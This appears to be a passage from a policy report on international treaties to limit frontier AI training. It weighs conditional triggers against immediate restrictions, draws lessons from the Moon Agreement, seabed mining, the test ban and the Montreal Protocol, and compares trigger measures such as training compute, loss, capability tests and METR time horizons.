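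That is a reasonable defence of leaving difficult subjects, such as the rights of digital beings, until people understand them better, but a poor reason to delay agreeing on the stop itself. If the parties have promised only to meet, the leading country can continue training while the others talk. Bargaining may also be harder by then. Before the trigger, no government knows for certain who will be ahead when it comes, so each has some reason to want fair terms. Afterwards, the leader knows it is ahead and has less reason to want them.

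### The case for restricting training now

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, would not wait for a trigger. Scher and colleagues work there, and the agreement they drafted in November 2025 would limit training as soon as it took effect. A coalition led by the United States and China would:

- forbid training runs of more than 10^24 operations;
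- require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24;
- leave smaller runs alone.

The hundred-day run would be 35 times over the limit. By 2025, several models had already exceeded it, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using existing models but could not train new ones on that scale.

Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research into better AI algorithms. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but a limit on operations gets weaker as methods improve. Progress can also be sudden, and they cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years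 of normal progress. A conditional agreement that limited only training compute would weaken in the same way once its restrictions took effect.

Their main argument is that AI could cause human extinction. They believe this would probably happen if AI far more capable than people were built with anything like current methods. But they argue that even a 10% chance should be enough to make governments act, since regulators routinely take strict measures against much less likely disasters.

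If the loss in the example rises from 20 to 1,000 and nothing else changes, restricting now is worth 0.2 × 1,000 − 10 = +190 to B, the sceptical state. B should then prefer restricting now to a conditional agreement unless r is above 0.96. It should be willing to restrict now even if it put the chance of danger at only 2%. The disagreement over whether that chance is 80% or 20%, which was the reason for having a trigger, therefore hardly matters.

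A government that still wants to wait must therefore assume something different, such as that the chance of extinction is far below 1%, that the restrictions would fail, or that they would cause losses much greater than 10. Losses that large are plausible, because MIRI's halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that it would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and markets, risk exposing sensitive information, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They argue that a race towards superintelligence would carry greater risks, including a greater risk of authoritarianism.

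The proposal does not settle the conditions for lifting the restrictions. Possible conditions include several years of demonstrated success in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, a consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored development project. A country that wanted to leave earlier would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. This is a much heavier exit requirement than those in the past treaties reviewed for the paper.

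MIRI's plan has the same political problem as state A in the example. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. They estimated that the United States would gain only about six months by pausing alone before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They therefore sketched a path with six stages, which they present as a hypothetical scenario:

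1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin sharing information.
2. Officials open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on high-consequence systems, and give notice of large training runs.
3. The two governments negotiate the limits and test ways to check how chips are used.
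4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. The world works on alignment, misuse, unemployment and the concentration of power.
6. Developers build superintelligence safely, using the solutions found in stage five.

The current US-China dialogue overlaps with the first two stages, particularly in the channel for reporting incidents, but neither government has promised to go further.

The early stages of MIRI's path look much like the dormant phase of a conditional agreement. But parties to a conditional agreement have already promised what they will do when the trigger is met, while nothing on MIRI's path obliges them to move from stage three to stage four. They move when their leaders are alarmed enough. It is uncertain what would alarm them, but it might well be a test result or accident of the kind that could serve as a trigger. MIRI itself includes research on "trigger points" for safety measures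 in its list of steps for today.

If both governments were willing to restrict training now, MIRI's agreement would avoid the risk of a late trigger, and A should prefer it unless r was very high. As long as one of them is unwilling, A can only choose between a conditional promise and no promise. The best argument against the conditional promise is that it might reduce the pressure for a stronger agreement.

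### What happened to earlier deferred promises

States have postponed difficult obligations before. Each case below tests part of the idea, though none involved a restriction that began when a technology became dangerous.

The Moon Agreement comes closest to having a technological trigger. Article 11(5) of the UN General Assembly's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979) commits the parties to establish an international regime for exploiting the Moon's resources "as such exploitation is about to become feasible". Until then, they must report any resources they discover, as far as practicable. The regime must provide for safe and orderly development and equitable sharing of the benefits, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that contributed to exploring the Moon.

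The agreement contains no test for when mining is about to become feasible and assigns nobody to decide. Once it has been in force for five years, a third of the parties can request a review conference, which the UN Secretary-General convenes if a majority agree. The conference must consider how to set up the regime, taking new technology into account. The parties therefore agreed to negotiate at an undefined time and left almost all the terms for later.

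The Moon Agreement needed only five ratifications to enter into force, so it took effect without the states most likely to mine the Moon. According to a 2019 United Nations paper, 18 states had ratified it, not including the United States, Russia or China. Critics mostly objected to its principle that the Moon's resources are the "common heritage of mankind", and to what that might mean for property rights, rather than to the deferred regime. The agreement shows that a treaty requiring few ratifications can take effect while binding few of the countries that matter. Its parties have not yet had to keep their deferred promise, so it offers no evidence on whether states would keep one.

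The deadline under the "two-year rule" for seabed mining has passed. The rule is part of a 1994 agreement on applying the seabed provisions of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor outside national waters, but its 36-member Council must adopt the mining regulations by consensus, so one objector could block them indefinitely, as the lawyer Pradeep Singh explained in DSM Observer's *Interview with Pradeep A. Singh*.

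The rule was meant to keep unfinished regulations from holding up mining applications indefinitely. A state that intends to apply for approval of a mining plan can ask the Council to finish the regulations within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it "shall nonetheless consider and provisionally approve such plan of work" (quoted in Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2023). Nauru, a Pacific island state, made this request in June 2021 on behalf of its contractor, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. The two years ended on 9 July 2023, before the regulations were ready.

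The date was indisputable, but the members disagreed about what it required. Nauru (2023) argued that the Authority now had to consider and provisionally approve a pending application. RIFS (2023), a German research institute, argued that the Council could refuse an application or postpone considering it. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Co-Facilitators' Briefing Note* (2023), a few delegations thought the Council only had to do its best to meet the deadline and could keep negotiating afterwards. In a decision of 21 July 2023, the Council of the International Seabed Authority (2023) restated its view that commercial mining should not take place without regulations. It left the meaning of the rule open until somebody applied.

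Three years later, the regulations were still unfinished and nobody had applied to the Authority to mine. Support for delay had grown, and by the end of July 2026, 46 countries favoured a moratorium or precautionary pause, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). That month, the Authority extended the exploration contract of Nauru's contractor, according to PINA's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026), which uses a newer name for Nauru.

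The contractor's parent company, The Metals Company, has also applied to the United States for permission to mine in international waters, because the country is not a party to the Law of the Sea convention and has its own seabed mining law. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, writes that the United States has begun to license such mining. That claim was premature for at least this application, since the company was still expecting a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

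Unlike the trigger in a conditional AI agreement, the rule's deadline was supposed to open the way to an activity, not stop one. The rule still shows that drafters should define the consequence of a trigger as carefully as the trigger itself. A phrase such as "halt potentially unsafe training" could cause the same kind of argument as "consider and provisionally approve". The case also shows how a company can try to bypass an unfinished regime through a state that never joined it. It is still unknown what the Council would do with a real application.

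Seabed mining also suggests that waiting doesn't always let an industry become entrenched. Many contractors have spent much less on exploration than they projected, and they attribute this to the lack of mining regulations. They need the Authority's approval to mine, so uncertainty discourages them from investing. AI developers would need no such approval while the agreement was dormant, and uncertainty might encourage them to build as much as possible before the restrictions began.

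The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 listed states ratify it. These states took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors, so the list covers the countries most able to build a bomb. At the end of 2023, nine ratifications were missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel had signed but not ratified, and Russia had just revoked its ratification.

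In practice, this requirement gave each listed state a veto over the whole treaty. A conditional AI agreement with a similar list might never reach its dormant phase, even with an excellent trigger. But the test ban shows that preparation can begin before a treaty is in force. A commission in Vienna has built a worldwide network of about 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, but on-site inspections cannot start until the treaty enters into force. From 1999 to the end of 2023, no country except North Korea is known to have carried out a nuclear test, though the treaty may not be the reason, since the major powers also had political and technical reasons to stop.

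An AI agreement could require only the United States and China to ratify, which would reduce the number of vetoes to two. Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt confined to those two countries would probably hold for a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up. The agreement would still need a way to bring in other countries after it took effect.

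## Could thresholds be revised the way the Montreal Protocol revises its limits?

An AI agreement's initial threshold will probably be wrong within a few years. A compute threshold gets looser as methods improve, and a test may turn out too easy or too hard. If every state had to ratify each correction, the agreement would soon fall behind the technology.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Its parties can tighten an existing limit with a decision that binds all of them without ratification. This method of revision might suit a conditional agreement, although the Protocol itself is not one, because its limits began on set dates.

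### How an adjustment works

The treaty calls such a change an adjustment. Article 6 provides for the expert assessment that comes first, and UNEP's *Article 2*, the current text as published by the UN Environment Programme, sets out the rest:

1. Expert panels review the science, the available technology and the costs. The parties must carry out an assessment at least every four years, and the panels have a year to report.
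2. The treaty's secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. At the meeting, the parties "make every effort" to reach consensus.
4. If they fail, they can vote. An adjustment needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
5. The UN Secretary-General notifies every party, and the adjustment takes effect six months later unless the decision sets a different date.

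Suppose 100 developing and 50 developed countries vote on an adjustment. It needs 100 votes to pass, including at least 51 from developing countries and 26 from developed countries. It would therefore fail if all 100 developing countries supported it but no developed country did.

Under the original 1987 text, also published as UNEP's *Article 2*, the two-thirds majority needed to revise limits had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the restricted chemicals, which favoured the heaviest users. The parties replaced this rule with the double majority in 1990. An AI agreement that weighted votes by computing power would have a similar bias. The United States probably has well over half of the world's AI computing power, so it could block any change by itself.

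An adjustment also binds the states that voted against it. A state that cannot accept one has to give a year's notice and leave the treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), which reviews the exit terms of past treaties, reports that no state has done so.

Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The 1987 text allowed additions by a two-thirds vote, but the parties deleted that clause in 1990. This suggests that governments were willing to be outvoted on the size of a limit they had already accepted, but less willing on what the treaty covered.

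### From a 50% cut to a ban

The original treaty would only have halved the use of the main CFCs. Adjustments in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992 turned this cut into a ban and brought its date forward. The table gives the limits on consumption for developed countries, as a percentage of their 1986 level.

| Agreed in | Limits on the main CFCs |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 100% from July 1989, 80% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 |
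| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 |

In five years, then, the limit for 1998 went from 50% to nothing, apart from small exemptions for essential uses.

The London meeting also shows that an adjustment can take effect much faster than an amendment. The adjustments that the parties agreed on 29 June 1990 entered into force on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment from the same meeting, printed in UNEP's *Annex II* (1990), added carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and further CFCs. It did not enter into force until August 1992, and then only for the states that had ratified it.

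Some adjustments change only a few words. In 1995 the parties lowered a cap on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a milder substitute for CFCs, by replacing "Three point one" with "Two point eight", according to UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. The figures are percentages of a country's 1989 CFC consumption, which form one part of the formula for the cap. An AI agreement could similarly revise a compute threshold by changing only its exponent.

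The parties appear to have adopted all their adjustments by consensus, without ever needing a vote. The possibility of a vote may have encouraged holdouts to compromise, but nobody knows whether a major producer would have obeyed an adjustment it had voted against.

The 1987 text also contained a useful default. The stricter 50% limit would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties, representing two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it.

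### The 0.3-kilogram threshold

Article 5 of the Protocol makes a country's obligations depend on a measured threshold. A developing country could delay its compliance by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the original controlled chemicals, with each chemical weighted by the damage it does to ozone. It could qualify on the day it joined or at any time until 1 January 1999.

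Crossing this line changes the obligations of only one country rather than every party, so Article 5 is not the kind of trigger a conditional AI agreement needs. It does show that states will accept different duties based on a number. The number was fairly easy to establish because it required only trade and production statistics and a population count. However, governments supplied the statistics themselves, and a government close to the line had a reason to report a low figure.

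The London Amendment supplemented the delay with a Multilateral Fund to pay the agreed extra costs of compliance in developing countries. If the money or technology proved inadequate, a developing country could notify the secretariat that it was unable to comply, which suspended the usual procedure against violators until the parties met to discuss the case.

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its limits on CFCs, and each country that used the delay added a modest amount to the global total. A similar delay for countries with little computing power would be much more dangerous in an AI agreement, because an exempt country could host a training run that all the others had agreed to prevent. The agreement could instead give these countries money or access to existing models while still holding them to the limit.

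### Pressure to join

The Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Its parties had to ban imports of the original controlled chemicals from non-parties from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. They also agreed to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and to stop importing those products from non-parties. A meeting of the parties could exempt a non-party from the bans if it found that the country was complying anyway.

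A further clause addressed the weakness of amendments, which is that countries can refuse to ratify them. A state that had not accepted the controls in force for a chemical counted as a non-party for that chemical, so a country that refused to ratify an amendment risked losing its trade in the chemicals the amendment covered.

*From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper on how states could coordinate geoengineering, credits much of the Protocol's success to these restrictions and the fund. The AI equivalent would be to withhold advanced chips, and the machines that make them, from states that rejected an agreement or a later amendment. This would work best against countries that cannot make their own chips and least well against China, which has been building its own chip industry in response to American export controls.

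### The CFC that should not have been there

*From Particles to Policy* also argues that the Protocol worked because it measured compliance by the production and consumption of chemicals, which are easier to measure than the thickness of the ozone layer. That is mostly right, but countries report these figures themselves, and at least one large violation did not show up in them.

Every country was supposed to stop producing CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Stephen Montzka and colleagues examined measurements of the gas from remote stations around the world. Its concentration fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, as expected, but then only about half as fast. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000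 tonnes, or 25%. Leaks from old refrigerators and buildings could not easily explain this, so somebody was probably making new CFC-11, and the evidence pointed to eastern Asia.

In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Matt Rigby and colleagues traced at least 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern mainland China. They combined readings from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan with models of how winds had carried the gas there. Emissions from eastern mainland China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the increase coming mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. After the findings became public and China acted against illegal producers, global emissions fell sharply, and by 2019 they were back at about their earlier level.

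The scientists could do this because CFC-11 has no significant natural source, stays in the air for about 50 years and drifts across borders. A training run uses electricity and produces heat, but so does a data centre that is only running finished models. Scientists at a station in another country could not trace the heat back to the run, and nothing remains in the air after the run ends. Inspectors therefore need access to chips, data centres or people, which a government can refuse.

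Even with such a good tracer, more than five years passed between the first rise in emissions and the 2018 paper. The ozone layer could withstand that delay, but a hundred-day training run like the one described in section one, if begun when emissions first rose, would have ended years before the paper appeared.

### What an AI agreement could adjust

In an AI agreement modelled on the Protocol, lowering a limit on training from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 operations would be an adjustment. So would reducing the number of chips that an owner may keep outside a monitored facility. In the example from section one, where a system passes by completing eight of ten research projects, the parties could lower the pass mark to six by adjustment. Extending a treaty on training to cover the *running* of existing models would be an amendment.

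The distinction matters because developers can shift to whatever a treaty does not cover. The chemical industry did this lawfully when it replaced CFCs partly with HCFCs, which the parties brought under control with an amendment in 1992, and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The parties added HFCs in the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which entered into force in 2019 but was not ratified by the United States until 2022. If an AI treaty limited only the first and largest stage of training, companies could likewise shift their computing power to later stages, and closing that gap could take years.

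Several prominent draft AI agreements use parts of the Montreal procedure, but none copies it in full. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold above which training is forbidden. Miotti and Wasil call the threshold an imperfect proxy and expect dangerous systems to need less computing power over time.

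The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI goes further. Its technical body would test models trained below the limit to learn whether the limit was still low enough, which is roughly the job of the ozone panels. If delay would create a security risk, the head of that body could immediately change the limit on training, the permitted size of unmonitored chip clusters or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto.

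Under the Protocol, forbidding a new kind of activity would require an amendment. MIRI's draft lets officials forbid a new kind of research overnight, which closes gaps quickly but gives them a great deal of power. Countries outside the council would have no vote on these changes or on amendments, which take effect once the council's members agree. Britain or India might hesitate to join on those terms.

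Another version of the draft, *Article XIV* from If Anyone Builds It, gives the wider membership more protection. A majority of the council could approve changes to definitions and methods. An amendment that the council recommended would pass unless a state rejected it within 90 days, so any single state could block an amendment, but only by actively rejecting it.

Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, consider a broader model, a framework convention that starts with general duties and adds detailed protocols later. They warn that a single detailed treaty could lock in the rules for decades, because states find treaties hard to amend. But protocols can be slow too. The Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after the UN climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it. The Montreal Protocol is the exception, taking effect four months after its parent convention.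 They therefore recommend a hybrid that sets specific, verifiable duties from the start wherever states already agree, and lists protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps by set dates.

The Protocol's two-thirds voting rule makes sense only with many members. If the United States and China were the only parties, a two-thirds majority would require both of them, which is the same as consensus. Voting becomes useful as membership grows, but the two countries would then have to accept that others could outvote them, and MIRI's draft assumes that they would not.

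In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a US federal appeals court refused to enforce decisions that the Protocol's parties had made after ratification about exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide. The court saw a constitutional difficulty in letting an international body make American law in this way. Those decisions were not adjustments under Article 2(9), so the ruling does not settle how courts would treat an adjustment. Even so, Congress would be wise to explicitly authorise later changes to an AI agreement's thresholds when it approves the agreement.

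### Twelve months is a long time

Under the Montreal procedure, a proposal is circulated at least six months before the meeting, and the change normally enters into force six months after the notice, so a revision normally takes at least 12 months.

The evaluator METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), found that the length of task AI models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, was doubling about every 3.6 months. In 12 months it would double 12 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 3.3 times:

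2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

If the best public models could complete 27-hour tasks when a party proposed a new threshold, they could complete tasks of 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, by the time the threshold took effect.

| Procedure | Time before the change takes effect | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| New expert assessment, then an adjustment | 24 months | about 100-fold |
| Adjustment | 12 months | 10-fold |
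| Approval if no state objects | 90 days | 1.8-fold |
| Immediate provisional change | none | none |

In practice, adjustments can take longer than the minimum. The London adjustments entered into force more than eight months after the meeting. Adding the six months' notice required beforehand brings the total to over 14 months, which corresponds to about a 15-fold increase. The parties also normally meet only once a year, so a proposal that just misses the deadline can be delayed by another year.

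The result depends heavily on the doubling time. With the seven-month doubling time that METR reported in 2025, the increase over 12 months would be only about 3.3-fold. The trend may not continue, and a system that can do tasks ten times as long is not necessarily ten times as dangerous.

The calculation applies mainly to the dormant phase, when nothing restrains development. Once restrictions begin, frontier models should improve more slowly, and the main reason to lower a compute limit is that training becomes more efficient. If the number of operations needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues estimated, a limit that was right when proposed would be three times too high a year later. The parties could correct for this by setting the limit at a third of the figure needed when it was proposed. A 12-month procedure might therefore be fast enough to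 adjust limits in the active phase, but it is far too slow to fix a badly chosen trigger.

### Faster versions

The simplest way to save time is to agree on the changes in advance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Heim and Koessler, distinguishes fixed thresholds that a regulator updates from thresholds that move by a rule. The European Union chose the first kind, as did the United States in an executive order it has since revoked. A treaty could instead lower its limit by a factor of three every year unless the parties voted to stop it, much as the 1987 Montreal Protocol did with its 50% cut.

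Such a schedule cannot run for very long. Starting from MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations, it would reach 10^22 in a little over four years, and MIRI would leave training below that level unrestricted, partly so that hobbyists would not break the rules by accident. Restricting research, as MIRI proposes, would let the schedule run longer. The schedule would also be wrong if progress came in jumps.

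With a standing panel, states would not have to assemble experts from scratch each time. The Montreal Protocol has in effect had one for years, because its assessment panels keep working between their four-yearly reports. An AI panel could publish monthly updates and recommend a change as soon as its tests showed a need for one, but this would save little time if states then waited a year to act.

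Shorter notice periods would help more. The Protocol already lets the parties set a different date for entry into force, and an AI agreement could reduce both six-month periods to 30 days. Over those two months, task length would grow by a factor of about 1.5. For ozone, the six months gave governments time to write regulations and factories time to change their equipment. A company can stop a training run in a day, but a government needs legal authority to order this, so states would have to pass laws granting it during the dormant phase.

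Provisional effect is the fastest option, and MIRI's draft includes it, but either China or the United States could veto an emergency limit by withholding approval, and the limit would lapse after thirty days. Drafters could instead keep a tighter limit in force until the parties voted to remove it. States would then worry that officials might tighten the limit too readily, or time a change to stop a rival's training run. A cap on how far officials could move the limit by themselves, perhaps a factor of three each year, would reduce that danger. Raising a limit can safely take longer, since a delay would forgo some benefits but not reduce safety.

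A procedure for revising thresholds cannot by itself make states follow the new ones. Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses chips with built-in mechanisms that would enforce agreed rules. An agreement would have to limit how powerful a chip or cluster could be without these mechanisms, and tighten that limit if unprotected systems proved more dangerous than expected. A country able to make its own chips could ignore the tighter limit, since the mechanisms in other countries' chips would not stop it. Aarne and Petrie conclude that states would have to renegotiate these thresholds continuously.

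### Was ozone an easy problem?

The procedure's speed may matter less than the problem it dealt with. Tom Dlal, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls ozone depletion "an exceptionally easy problem to solve". A few companies made CFCs in a small number of plants, and substitutes were easy to find. A commenter objected that ozone still needed international cooperation, and that only a handful of companies build frontier AI.

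The reply is right that frontier AI has few developers, just as CFCs had few major producers. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. But concentration helped with CFCs partly because the main producers could make money from the alternatives. DuPont came to support international limits in 1986 and later sold substitutes for the chemicals it gave up. A frontier AI company has no obvious substitute to sell. It could sell access to older models or build narrow systems for medicine and science, but neither would satisfy customers who want a more capable general model, and the company would still fear a rival that kept developing more capable ones.

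*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists three conditions for the Protocol's success: clear scientific agreement on the danger, known alternatives and help with the costs. It adds that AI moves faster than environmental problems, involves more kinds of actors and has more immediate effects on competition. Scientific agreement may be the hardest condition to reproduce. An adjustment begins with an assessment that most parties trust, but governments that disagree about whether AI is dangerous may interpret the same test results differently.

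Finke doubts that an AI agreement should follow the same order as the ozone treaties. Governments adopted the ozone convention in 1985 without binding cuts and worked out the limits two years later. They could wait because ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear. AI progress is fast and exponential, so Finke would put restrictions in place first and let later negotiations decide when to relax them. On this view, the ozone treaties are a poor argument for a dormant phase, even if their method of adjustment is worth copying.

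The people drafting AI treaties are cautious about the comparison too. Scher called the Protocol an "interesting precedent" in a talk titled *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* According to the MIRI paper, past agreements show that such mechanisms are politically and practically feasible, but do not guarantee that they would work for AI.

The largest difference is probably what a cheat could gain. Whoever made the illegal CFC-11 got a cheap ingredient for foam. The extra emissions did some harm, but they gave China no power over other countries, and its government had little reason to protect the producers once scientists had found them. A state that secretly trained a much more capable AI system might gain a lasting military or economic advantage, and its government might be running the project itself. Every downward adjustment would also increase the reward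 for cheating, because it would widen the lead a cheat could gain over states that complied.

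## What should the trigger measure?

The trigger in the invented agreement between A and B was a pass on a test of research ability. Negotiators could instead choose something quite different, such as the size of a training run or a serious accident. A good trigger should meet four requirements:

- It starts the restrictions while governments can still prevent the danger.
- It tracks the danger, so that harmless systems rarely set it off and dangerous ones rarely escape it.
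- Rivals can measure it alike, so that American and Chinese testers who examine the same system get the same answer.
- It is hard to game, so that a company cannot hold the reading down while it carries on with the dangerous work.

None of the five main candidates meets all four.

| Candidate | Early enough | Tracks the danger | Measured alike | Hard to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Less and less | Mostly | Partly |
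| Tests of dangerous abilities | Depends on the test | Best of the five | Only with a shared test | No |
| Length of tasks AI can do | Probably | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| AI's share of AI research | Probably | Only for self-improvement | No | No |
| Serious incidents | Rarely | Yes | Partly | No |

### Training compute

Compute is the easiest to measure. Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of it as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". It is also somewhat related to danger, because models trained with more operations have tended to be more capable. But this is only an observed pattern, and it may not hold for new training methods.

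The limits in proposed international agreements differ by a factor of more than 10,000. Robert Trager and colleagues suggested 10^24 operations and the campaign group PauseAI suggested 10^25, in addition to the limits in the drafts by Miotti and Wasil, by Bilge, and by MIRI.

| Operations | Proposal | What happens above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Miotti and Wasil | Developers must show that they follow safeguards |
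| 10^23 | Bilge | Only a joint international laboratory may train |
| 10^24 | Trager and colleagues | Regulation applies |
| 10^24 | Miotti and Wasil; MIRI | Nobody may train |
| 10^25 | PauseAI | Regulation applies |
| 2.5 × 10^25 | Bilge | Nobody may train |

The lower figures leave a margin for progress, which in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* includes both better algorithms and better ways of prompting a finished model. PauseAI set its figure closer to the frontier of its day and combined it with other conditions, such as whether developers expected a model to exceed GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler treat any such figure as a first filter that selects models for closer examination, and want regulators to add other measures.

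None of these figures could serve as a trigger now, because developers have already passed them all. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the European Union's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028. An agreement triggered at 10^25 would enter the active phase on the day it took effect, so it would not be conditional. The trigger would have to be higher than the largest training run so far.

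Even a higher compute threshold might miss highly capable models. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that many took considerably fewer, and that the total includes the later stages of training. backslashN called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because a smaller and less visible cluster of chips could train such models.

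Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" doesn't rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more. Nesov guessed that one of them, Fable 5.0, took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that methods found since then would reduce this to about 10^26. If that is right, the most dangerous abilities still require a very large run, but a limit of 10^26 would now do little to keep others from matching that model.

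Compute thresholds are also becoming easier to game. When European officials drafted the AI Act, pretraining, the first stage of training, accounted for 90% to 99% of total compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now get much of their improvement in other ways, such as using one model to write training data for another, and existing rules often exclude the computation this takes. A company near the threshold could stay under it by shifting more of its work to uncounted computation.

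OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would cross a limit only once it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied by publishing Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit on its own, because it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems by trial and error.

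Models with similar loss can differ in capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, Radar Digital reports. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. Companies also calculate loss on different texts, so rivals could not compare their numbers without agreeing on a common set. And a limit on loss alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could make models less safe.

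### Tests of dangerous abilities

A test can examine the danger itself, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, but interpreting the result is much harder. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the researcher Luca Righetti argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that cannot answer questions about biology is unlikely to help a novice make a pathogen, but one that answers them all may still be of little help because the novice also needs equipment, materials and practical skill.

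Suppose testers give a biology test to 100 models, of which 20 could really help a novice and 80 could not. Of the 20 dangerous models, 19 pass, but so do 32 of the harmless ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Chance that a model with this result is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 19 | 32 | 19 ÷ 51 ≈ 37% |
| Fail | 1 | 48 | 1 ÷ 49 ≈ 2% |

A model has a 20% chance of being dangerous before the test, 2% if it fails, and only 37% if it passes. If a pass triggered the restrictions, the model that passed would more likely than not be harmless.

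This is consistent with the point in section one that success is better evidence than failure. Success shows that a model can do the task in the test, while Righetti's point is about whether a model that can do the task is dangerous. His conclusion about failures holds only if the testers got the model to perform as well as it can.

Righetti proposes starting from a result that would convince policymakers and the public, then working backwards to a practical test. One example is a randomised trial in which some non-experts work with the AI system and others work without it. Researchers then compare how far each group gets towards making a weapon, presumably with harmless substitutes. If ten times as many people succeeded with the system's help, even a sceptical government would find it hard to dismiss the result. But recruiting people and running laboratory work could take months, and better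 models might appear in the meantime. Testers could ask the quick questions first and run the trial only on models that answer them well.

Miotti and Wasil would require developers to give positive evidence that a model was safe. A trigger based on this requirement would start the restrictions when a developer failed to provide that evidence. It would catch more of the dangerous models but also many harmless ones, and a sceptical government such as state B would probably not sign.

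### METR's time horizon

Section four gave the lengths of tasks that models could complete half the time. METR calls these lengths 50% time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a horizon for any chosen level of reliability. To find one, METR has experts complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates their times. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results. If the curve predicts that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take an expert five hours, the model's 50% time horizon is five hours. The time the model takes does not affect its horizon. The 80% time horizon is shorter because models are more reliable on shorter tasks.

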